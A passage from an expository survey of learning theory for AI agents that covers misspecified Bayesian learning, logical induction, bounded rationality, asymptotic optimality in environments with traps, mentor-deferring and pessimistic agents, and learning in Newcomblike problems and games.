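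If behaviour converges, it must converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but learning may never reach a given equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo showed, as a partial converse, that agents who care only about the current period can converge to any given equilibrium if they make suitable mistakes that disappear over time.

### Which equilibria learning can reach

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, proved a stricter condition for agents that do not make such mistakes. If the agent eventually repeats one action forever, that action must be a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium. This means that for each best-fitting hypothesis (several may tie), the action is optimal under some belief limited to hypotheses that predict the same outcomes for that action as the best-fitting one does. The theorem holds for finitely many actions and outcomes and any discount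 factor. It requires that the agent's hypotheses allow exactly the outcomes that can occur, and that its prior does not become too thin around any hypothesis.

The condition is needed because of the random walk. Even if an agent always takes the same action, its beliefs swing between the tied hypotheses, and it will become almost certain of each at different times. If another action looks better under one of these hypotheses, the agent will eventually switch.

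Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a seller who can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. The most a customer will pay is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 7, but the seller believes the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The first range predicts 3/8 and the second 5/8, so the two are equally wrong, as in the fair coin example. The best price is 4 if the range is 0 to 8 and 5 if it is 2 to 10, so a run of customers who do not buy eventually makes the seller cut the price from 5 to 4. At 4, three-quarters of customers buy, as the 2 to 10 range predicts, and the seller returns to 5.

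If the seller considers only the next sale, the share of time it charges 5 approaches 100 per cent, because the symmetric walk can keep it there for extremely long periods, while the evidence at 4 soon leads it back to 5. It still leaves 5 infinitely often. The price of 5 is also the worse one, with an average revenue per customer of 2.5, compared with 3 at a price of 4.

An equilibrium is *uniformly strict* if its action is the only optimal one under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that these are exactly the equilibria whose action an agent will settle on with probability as close to one as desired, provided its beliefs start close enough to those hypotheses. From other starting beliefs, the agent may never settle on that action. But if the agent thinks its actions don't affect outcomes, it has some chance of settling on each uniformly strict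 equilibrium, whatever initial weights it gives its hypotheses.

For behaviour that does not settle on one action, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, studied the share of time an agent spends on each of finitely many actions. Those shares determine which hypotheses fit best, and the hypotheses determine what the agent does next. In the long run, the shares approximately follow

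$$\dot\sigma\in\Delta F\bigl(\Delta\Theta(\sigma)\bigr)-\sigma$$

ΔF(ΔΘ(σ)) contains every mixture of actions that the agent might choose when it believes only best-fitting hypotheses. The formula means that σ always moves towards one of these mixtures. If the shares converge, their limit is an equilibrium in a slightly broader sense, in which different beliefs may justify different actions. The shares are certain to converge if one equilibrium attracts them from every starting point at a uniform rate. The seller who charges 2 or 10 meets this condition, so the frequencies of the two prices converge even though the price itself never settles.

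In other cases, even the frequencies keep changing. Esponda and colleagues give an example with three actions in a cycle, where each action produces evidence that makes the next one look best. Because the frequencies average over the agent's whole past, new evidence takes longer and longer to shift them, and the agent stays with each action longer than the one before by a roughly constant factor. Any test of fixed length will eventually fit within the time the agent spends on one action, so the tester will see an agent that always does the same thing.

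Such cycles cannot occur if the hypotheses form a range from 0 to 1. Esponda and colleagues proved that the agent's beliefs then converge with probability one, provided that there is always a unique best fit, it satisfies a curvature condition, and only finitely many hypotheses can be equilibria.

### Settled and wrong

An agent's policy can settle while its beliefs don't. In another example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank either lets its currency float or pegs it to the dollar. While the currency floats, booms occur half the time, but the bank thinks the probability of a boom must be either 1/3 or 2/3, so its beliefs swing between the two forever. The bank also starts out nearly convinced that a peg would bring a speculative attack 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent, so it never tries a peg and never learns otherwise. Its average payoff is 0.5, but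 would be 1.15 with a peg.

The bank never sees the evidence that would correct its fear of attacks. A wrong model can also mislead an agent whose predictions are all accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a seller that chooses low or high output before a competitor does. The competitor's output is high two-thirds of the time when the seller's is low, but only one-third of the time when the seller's is high. The seller wrongly believes that the competitor cannot see its choice, and therefore that its choice does not affect the competitor's output.

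After producing little for a long time, the seller correctly expects high output from the competitor two-thirds of the time. It correctly estimates that low output earns 1.83, but it estimates 1.67 for high output, which would actually earn 2.33. It therefore stays with low output and indefinitely earns 0.5 less per period than it could. Every prediction it can check against its own data is right, and it is wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently. High output is also a uniformly strict equilibrium, so from any starting belief that rules out no probability, the seller has some chance of settling on either output level. An agent can therefore settle on a policy and have a perfect record of prediction without having found the right policy.

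Learning can lead an agent away from a policy that was right to begin with. Esponda and Pouzo discuss an agent that overestimates its ability, a case that Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack analysed in 2018. Average output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is the return to effort, and the agent has to learn θ. Suppose the true θ is 1 and the agent's true ability is 1, but it is permanently convinced that its ability is 2. If its payoff is output minus e²/2, where e is effort, the best effort equals θ.

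An agent that starts with the correct θ chooses an effort of 1, which is optimal. But it expects an output of 3 and gets 2, so it lowers its estimate of θ to 2/3 and works less. Output falls again, and effort eventually settles at about 0.62. The agent blames the low output on the world instead of on its fixed, mistaken belief about its own ability. An aligned agent with a similar fixed mistake might behave well at first but not keep doing so as it learned.

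The damage in this example shrinks to zero as the overconfidence does, but this is not always so. Esponda and Pouzo report a result by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii about an agent that slightly underestimates how often it would succeed without effort. The agent makes less effort as it grows more confident in its ability, and at very low effort, the successes it can't explain fit a high ability better than its true one. However small the initial error, the agent ends up certain that its ability is the highest it considers possible.

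### Ways to guard against a wrong model

A richer set of hypotheses can solve this if it includes the truth. If the agent watching the fair coin adds ½ to its set, its beliefs converge to the truth. A finer set that still omits the truth may only make the error smaller. With hypotheses at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, the agent's beliefs swing forever between 0.45 and 0.55. The agent loses only about 0.007 bits per flip, but a policy that depends on whether heads or tails seems more likely still never settles.

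The extreme version is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment. Its predictions are guaranteed to be nearly as good in total as those of any computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing optimality results for its actions assume realizability, and that AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not among its own hypotheses. Reflective oracles are mathematical devices that randomise their answers where self-reference would cause a contradiction. They allow agents to reason about others as powerful as themselves, but these agents need unlimited processing power.

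*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs sets of hypotheses in which each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. Under its assumptions, the agent's predictions eventually become indistinguishable from the truth. This shows that an agent can include itself in its model without contradiction, but not that a machine much smaller than its world could store and use such a model.

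A more modest approach is to test the model. The agent, or someone supervising it, could compare the two coin hypotheses with an alternative, such as a fair coin, and raise an alarm once the data are 1,000 times as likely under the alternative as under each of the two. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a theorem by Jean Ville guarantees that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in 1,000. If the coin is in fact fair, the alarm usually goes off within a few hundred flips.

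An alarm does not supply a better model, though, and the test can detect only errors that affect the data the agent sees. It would never flag the seller who always produces little, because that seller's predictions are correct. To discover the mistake, the seller would have to try high output for a while, and such experiments may be unacceptable if the untried action could be dangerous.

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an agent could hold the hypothesis that a coin's probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6 but may change from flip to flip, without knowing what makes it change.

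Suppose an agent can pay a fee of 0.1 to bet on each flip of the fair coin, winning or losing 1. The Bayesian agent with the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3 is nearly always confident enough to bet, keeps switching sides, and loses 0.1 per bet on average. The agent with the imprecise hypothesis calculates that the expected result of betting on either side could be as low as −0.3. It declines every bet and loses nothing, so its policy is settled even though it never learns the exact probability.

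Infra-Bayesianism aims to guarantee a minimum result. If the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets, and the sets can be learned, the agent's long-run result should be nearly as good as the best worst-case result for that set. This requires much less than an exact description of the world. Wider sets are more likely to contain the true environment, but they lower the guaranteed minimum. For example, if the coin's true probability of heads were 0.6, the agent that declines every bet would give up an average gain of 0.1 per flip.

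## Limited computation and the cost of guaranteed optimality

An agent can have a correct model of its environment and still not know what to do, because working out what the model implies takes too long. Suppose the cleaning robot has an exact map of a building and has to find the shortest round trip through 20 rooms. The map gives the robot all the information it needs, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost two years. Much faster methods exist, but every known exact method can still take time that grows exponentially with the number of rooms.

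Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about mathematical truths. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In standard logic every statement implies every mathematical truth, so a perfectly consistent agent must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that can hold reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements before it can prove them.

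### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor is an agent that sets a price between $0 and $1 on every statement in a formal language and revises its prices every day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.30 represents a probability of 30 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven statements.

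A trader is a method for deciding each day, from the prices so far, which shares to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its orders for day n grows at most polynomially with n. Write Dₙ for the statements proven by day n, and W for any assignment of "true" and "false" to all statements that Dₙ does not yet rule out by simple propositional logic. If Tᵢ is the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, the trader exploits the market when the set of values

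$$\Bigl\{\,W\Bigl(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Bigr)\ :\ n\ge 1,\ W\text{ consistent with }D_n\Bigr\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 dollars forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader could have lost at most 4.50 dollars before then. From day 10 on, every share is known to be worth 1 dollar, so the trader's net worth is 0.50 dollars times the number of days and grows without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

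Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market by combining all efficiently computable traders into one, giving each a fixed weight and a budget it cannot overspend. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore stays below 1 dollar, and no single trader can gain without limit.

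Such prices exist only because the definition requires traders to respond continuously to prices. Continuity means that a trader that buys at 0.40 and sells at 0.60 does neither at some price in between. Without this rule, a statement asserting that its own price is below 0.50 could have no stable price. A trader could buy it whenever the price was below 0.50, since it would then be true, and sell it otherwise.

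### Beliefs that settle without a deadline

The criterion implies that every price converges. If a price fell below $0.40 and rose above $0.60 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one. It would earn at least $0.20 each time and never risk more than $0.40. The Bayesian agent that watched a fair coin and alternated forever between two wrong hypotheses would have lost money without limit to such a trader.

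The limits are also consistent with each other. Prices approach 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. If two statements provably exclude each other, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. A statement that can be neither proved nor refuted has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1.

A simpler agent could also get every theorem right in the limit by giving each statement a probability of 0 until it found a proof, but a logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but may take longer than the age of the universe. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the claim for input n still approaches 1 as n grows. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the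 digits of π, the probability it assigns on day n to "the n-th digit of π is a 7" approaches 0.10.

None of these theorems gives a usable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could calculate, for every provable statement and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. Anyone could then decide whether a statement is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a day after the calculated one on which the price is outside that margin. If the statement is provable, the first search finds a proof. If not, the limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for any theory strong enough to describe computation, so no such program exists. Each provable statement still has such a day for every margin, and somebody may be able to calculate it in particular cases.

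*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It considers more traders every day, so the time and memory it needs grow without limit. Although each day's calculation is finite, the algorithm is therefore not a bounded agent in the strict sense used by Abel and colleagues.

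### Why settled beliefs do not settle decisions

A logical inductor does not choose actions, and using its prices to choose them is difficult, partly because the prices can settle too late. Suppose that on each day n somebody offers the robot a bet on the 2ⁿ-th binary digit of π. When the robot has to decide, the price of a statement about that digit is probably still near 0.50. The price eventually approaches 0 or 1, but only long after the bet is over, so the robot always has to decide using prices that have not settled.

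The other difficulty concerns actions the agent does not take. A robot convinced that opening a certain door would be disastrous never opens it. Bets on what would happen if it did are never settled, so no trader can profit by correcting a mistaken price. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that maximising expected reward with a logical inductor's probabilities fails for this reason. The agent could solve the problem by sometimes acting at random, but they do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on randomness.

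### Hypotheses that promise rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues instead define rationality in terms of the rewards the agent actually receives. In each round t, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates a reward eₜ between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward rₜ. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward pₜ in each round. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if pₜ exceeds eₜ. It tests a hypothesis by choosing the option the hypothesis recommends.

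A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions. The first is that it doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0$$

The second concerns each hypothesis's record, which is the total by which rewards exceeded its promises in the set M of rounds in which the agent tested it:

$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\ t\le T}(r_t-p_t)$$

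If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record at the times of rejection must go to minus infinity. So the agent may keep ignoring an attractive promise only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the hypothesis keeps failing.

Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it did, and could avoid ever having to reject a hypothesis by always estimating 1.

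An agent that runs an auction among hypotheses meets both conditions. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and takes the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the agent's reward.

Suppose that in every round the robot can either do a job that pays 0.6 or bet on one digit of a long calculation. The bet pays 1 or 0, and the robot can predict the result no better than a fair coin toss. One hypothesis recommends the bet and predicts a payoff of 0.9, and the other recommends the job and predicts 0.6. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1.

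| Round | Bid for betting | Bid for the job | Choice | Reward | Wealth of the betting hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | bet | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | bet | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | job | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | job | 0.6 | 0.2 |

After two tests the betting hypothesis has a record of −0.8 and can no longer outbid the other. With no further mechanism, a good hypothesis that had bad luck at the start would never get another chance, so the auction also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, for instance 1/(4t) in round t. These allowances sum to infinity, so the betting hypothesis will always be able to win again. But it loses at least 0.1 on average with each further bet, so the robot will on average bet fewer than 50 times in the first million rounds. The robot's average reward approaches 0.6, although its choices never settle completely.

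If the job paid only 0.4, the robot would learn to bet. A hypothesis that promised 0.49 for betting would gain about 0.01 per test, so its record would keep rising and the robot could not reject it forever.

The agent needs the promises because average rewards can be misleading. Suppose one rule always takes the best offer and another takes the worst offer above ½. If the agent tests the first rule on days when the two offers are 0.2 and 0.4, and the second on days when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6. An agent that compared these averages would prefer the worse rule. But if the first rule promises exactly the best offer each day, its reward always matches its promise, and the agent can reject it only finitely often.

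The same reasoning proves the main theorem about long-run choices. Suppose that in every round the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed reward of at least some efficiently computable amount. Then its long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. If the options' rewards are random, or only look random to an agent with limited computing power, its long-run average reward is at least the average of their expected values.

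Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs more time than the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly more. If it had only the same amount, some hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would not meet the second condition.

The guarantee again has no deadline, and it covers only the reward in the current round. A hypothesis that recommends an irreversible action can earn its promised reward even if the action ruins every later round.

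### Optimal in every environment

A more ambitious guarantee would cover an agent that plans ahead in an environment it knows nothing about. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider the class of all deterministic environments that a computer could simulate. In such an environment, the next observation and reward may depend on everything the agent has done. Let V*ₜ be the greatest discounted reward that any policy could get from time t onwards, given the agent's actual history, and let Vₜ be what the agent's own policy will get. Both are rescaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

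$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl(V^*_t-V_t\bigr)=0$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(V^*_t-V_t\bigr)=0$$

A weakly optimal agent may make infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as the share of time it spends on them shrinks to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable policy is even weakly optimal in this sense. If a program can calculate what the agent will do, another program can simulate an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent then gets no reward, although it could have got 1 at every step. They point out that such an environment is about as complex as the agent itself and that the world does not usually seem so hostile. A computable agent could still be optimal in a smaller class of environments, and they mention a large class of finite MDPs in which a randomised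 computable agent is optimal.

No deterministic policy, even an incomputable one, can be strongly optimal if the discounting is computable. Suppose moving up gives a reward of 0.5 and moving down gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, three moves down in a row reduce the agent's value from 0.5 to at most about 0.36, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making them. But another environment could be identical up to that time and afterwards give a reward of 1 for every move down from the third in a row. The agent would never discover this reward, so its value would be at most 0.5, while always moving down would give 0.81.

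Random exploration can avoid this problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent with a bounded planning horizon can be strongly optimal with probability one if it explores at random with a probability that shrinks to zero. The small chance of exploring hardly lowers the agent's expected reward, as calculated just before each step, but the agent still explores often enough to discover its mistakes.

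Lattimore and Hutter's own weakly optimal agent also explores at random. It goes through a list of all the environments in the class and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it begins a burst of about log t random actions. On average, it starts about 14 bursts in the first million steps, and they take up about 100 steps in total. No program can carry out the search for the first environment that fits, so no machine could run this agent.

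Lattimore and Hutter's theorem about this agent holds for a constant discount factor. If a reward at time k instead has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), then at any time t, half of the remaining weight is on rewards from time 2t onward. To rule out a better alternative, the agent would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it had already existed. This would take up too much of its time for any policy, computable or not, to be weakly optimal.

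The definitions also compare the agent only with what is still possible after its own past actions. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that traps itself in a "hell" therefore counts as optimal, just as the average regret of the robot that fell down a stairwell approaches zero.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that this is more than a loophole. Suppose the cleaning robot earns a reward of ½ per step for its usual work and often passes an open lift shaft. If it steps in, it is destroyed and gets 0 per step forever. In another possible building, a robot that steps into the shaft gets 1 per step forever. A robot can't tell the two buildings apart until it steps in.

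A robot that never stepped into the shaft would lose half the available reward forever in the second building, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. A robot guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in both buildings must therefore eventually step in. Doing so destroys it in the first building, but it still counts as asymptotically optimal.

This remains true even when there is evidence of danger. The robot may have watched a thousand other robots fall and break, but there is a computable environment in which all of them break and the next robot finds a reward. An agent with a guarantee for every computable environment has to allow for that one too.

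Changing how often the robot explores can't remove the conflict either. If the robot steps in with probability 1/t at each step t from the second onwards, its chance of surviving a million steps is one in a million. If the probability is 1/t² instead, half of all such robots never step in, but in the second building that half never finds the higher reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning roughly that the agent never reaches a point from which it can expect almost the maximum reward forever. Even a weakly optimal agent will then carry out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps occurring regularly. If it did not, it would miss the maximum reward in an environment that behaves like the real one until the agent has carried out the plan often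 enough, and then gives that reward forever.

So if the agent keeps getting chances to destroy itself, it will eventually take one. Otherwise, the chances must stop, for example because someone has locked the robot away, which is roughly what Cohen and colleagues mean by "incapacitated". With probability one, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

The result also applies to other harmful actions. If the robot regularly passes a fire door and can block it for a hundred steps, it will do so infinitely often unless something stops it first. A long record of good behaviour is no evidence against this. The theorem shows that a designer should not want an optimality guarantee in environments that contain traps. It does not show that ordinary learning systems will destroy themselves, because they have no such guarantee.

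### What safer guarantees give up

One reply is to assume that there are no traps, so that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer proved in 2010 that, under this assumption, an agent can learn an MDP with S situations and A actions so that its total loss over T steps grows at most like DS√(AT), apart from a logarithmic factor. D is the expected number of steps the fastest route takes between the two situations that are hardest to connect.

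For the cleaning robot, D is 2, because draining a full battery takes two steps on average and recharging takes one. Adding an open lift shaft makes D infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Designers can sometimes make the assumption true, for instance by fencing off the shaft, but only if they know where the traps are.

Another reply is to let a mentor do the exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator, more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation, and the probability of a handover shrinks to zero. The agent gives up any guarantee of finding a policy better than the mentor's. It may also still fall into a trap because of its own mistaken belief, and it is then only guaranteed to do at least as well as a mentor in the same trap.

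Vanessa Kosoy obtained a stronger result in 2019 by assuming more about the mentor. In her version, the mentor never enters a trap and has some chance of taking the best action. The agent then performs nearly as well as the best policy, not just the mentor's. Her proof covers only finite MDPs and a finite set of hypotheses that includes the true one, and the designer has to adjust the algorithm to the discount factor in advance.

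A pessimistic agent avoids actions that might be disastrous according to any hypothesis it takes seriously. In Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's 2020 version, the agent collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the shaft leading to a reward of 1 per step, and 0.1 to it leading to destruction. Maximising expected reward would make it step in, since 0.9 is more than ½. If the chosen total is 0.95, the robot has to consider both hypotheses, and it stays out because stepping in could get it 0. If the total is 0.8, it considers only the first hypothesis and steps in.

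Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to one as desired, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Because such an agent hardly explores, it too can defer to a mentor, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. However, it may also refuse new actions that would have been harmless or useful. If the shaft led to a higher reward, the pessimistic robot might never find it unless the mentor entered first.

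## Environments that predict the agent or learn from it

In all the environments so far, the agent's actions could change its situation, but the rules that determined an action's result did not depend on its policy. Each action therefore had a fixed correct value, which the proof that Q-learning converges requires. If people or other machines respond to the agent's policy, the correct values change whenever the policy does. Learning changes the policy, so it also changes the values the agent is trying to learn.

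*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving may well perform better. But if many such cars then always drive carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers may start to cut them off, which would lengthen journeys and remove some of the safety benefit. The experiment correctly measured how well careful driving works for a car that mixes the two styles, but not for a car that is known to be careful.

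### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, which are like finite MDPs except that the next situation and the reward may depend on the agent's policy π as well as the current situation and action. The quantity q_π(a | s) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in situation s when the agent's policy is π.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing a small prize. Beforehand, a predictor puts a large prize in the closed box if it expects the agent to leave the open one. In the version Bell and colleagues use, the large prize is worth 10 and the small one 5. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p on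 average, and taking both is worth 10p + 5.

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, whatever p is. But the agent's overall expected reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest if it always takes one box. The best policy therefore never takes the action with the higher value, which cannot happen in an MDP.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take is among the best available to an agent with that policy:

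$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\ \Rightarrow\ a\in\arg\max_b\, q_\pi(b\mid s)$$

Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner, which chooses actions by their estimated values, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. The theorem assumes that the probability of the agent taking an action with nearly the highest estimate approaches one, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the correct values for the final policy. Tabular Q-learning meets the second condition under its usual requirements for exploration and step sizes, provided that rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. The proof shows that if the final policy kept taking an inferior action, the agent would eventually estimate that action's value as lower than another's and stop taking it.

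An agent that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the agent could settle on taking one box because it never learns what taking both would yield.

The theorem leaves open whether a learner will settle on two boxes. Suppose an agent explores 1 per cent of the time, has a step size of 0.1, and currently estimates 9.9 for one box and 9.8 for two. Eventually it takes both boxes while exploring and receives 15, which raises the second estimate to 10.3 and makes two boxes its preferred choice. The predictor responds to the new policy by leaving the closed box empty, so the agent next receives only 5. The second estimate falls back to 9.8 and the agent returns to one box. In this regime it favours one box about 99 per cent of the time and never settles. An agent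 that starts out favouring both boxes, with low estimates for each choice, usually settles on both and earns about half as much as the agent that never settles.

### Death in Damascus

Other environments have a ratifiable policy that a learner cannot reach. In Death in Damascus, another puzzle from decision theory, an agent must spend the next day in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and chooses a city with the same probabilities. The agent gets 0 if they meet and 10 if they don't. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability p, its expected reward is 10(1 − p) in Damascus and 10p in Aleppo. These are equal only at p = ½, so that is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an expected reward of 5.

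Suppose the agent faces this choice every day, goes to the city with the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time, and has a step size of ½. The table shows the most likely course of events, in which the agent and Death both go to the agent's favourite city.

| Day | Estimate for Damascus | Estimate for Aleppo | City both choose | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Damascus | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Aleppo | 0 |
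| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Damascus | 0 |

By the third day the agent prefers Damascus again. An occasional escape earns it 10 and raises one of its estimates, but the cycle resumes. An agent that always favours one city or the other can't settle on choosing evenly between them, however long it learns. The agent's average reward is 1.8, but this drops to 0.2 if it explores only 1 per cent of the time, because it is easier to predict.

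The smoother softmax policy can do better. Bell and colleagues tested an agent using this kind of policy in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. The best policy in this variant, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The agent reliably found it as long as its temperature fell slowly enough.

Even a softmax learner can't settle in Bell and colleagues' Repellor Problem. The problem has three actions arranged in a circle, and when the policy is far from an even mix, each action's reward is the probability of the next action in the circle. An agent that mostly takes action 2 therefore does best to switch to action 1, then to action 3, and then back to action 2. The only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. But when all three probabilities are above a quarter, an additional reward favours whichever action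 the agent takes most, so learning pushes the policy away from the even mix. Bell and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the policy doesn't converge for a class of learners that includes softmax agents whose temperature falls slowly to zero.

Sometimes even the share of time spent on each action seems not to settle. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy as the agent, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. The agents kept moving from one action to another, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues could not prove that this goes on forever.

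They expect most real environments to respond only partly to the policy, as traffic does. Their theorems cover only agents that attach values to actions. Estimating the value of a whole policy instead would in principle avoid the problem, but they say it is unclear how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an infra-Bayesian agent, which judges a policy by its worst expected result, but only for problems with a single situation and finitely many outcomes.

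### Average play can settle while current play cycles

Unlike a predictor, which responds to the agent by a fixed rule, another learner also changes its own behaviour over time. Game theory studies such encounters, and its standard resting point is the Nash equilibrium, a set of possibly random strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability 1/2. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules for games, each player counts how often the other has shown each side and chooses the best reply to those frequencies.

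Suppose both start with heads and repeat their last choice when the counts are tied. The first player then shows heads 3 times, tails 10 times, heads 18 times and tails 26 times, and every later run is eight rounds longer than the one before. Around the millionth round, each player's runs last about 4,000 rounds, but each player's overall share of heads is within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that such overall shares approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss.

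If the first player were a guard who checks one of two doors each night, the guard would check both doors equally often overall. But a burglar who knew only the last few nights' choices could predict the next one almost perfectly.

Other learning rules have the same weakness. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results showing that long-run averages can converge even when play cycles or is chaotic, and notes that some modified algorithms, such as optimistic mirror descent, do converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. In general games, even the averages have weaker guarantees. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues describe the standard result that when players' average regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies of play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint patterns of play from which no player would gain by committing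 in advance to one fixed action. The players may coordinate in such a pattern, so it need not be a Nash equilibrium.

### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments can depend on the player's own payoffs and on everyone's actions, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most realistic learners are uncoupled, because other players' actions are much easier to observe than their payoffs.

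Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no smooth, deterministic, continuous-time uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one equilibrium. Under an uncoupled rule, each player's adjustments depend only on the current strategies and that player's own payoffs. Convergence here also requires small deviations from the equilibrium to shrink exponentially. The theorem doesn't assume that the players try to improve their payoffs.

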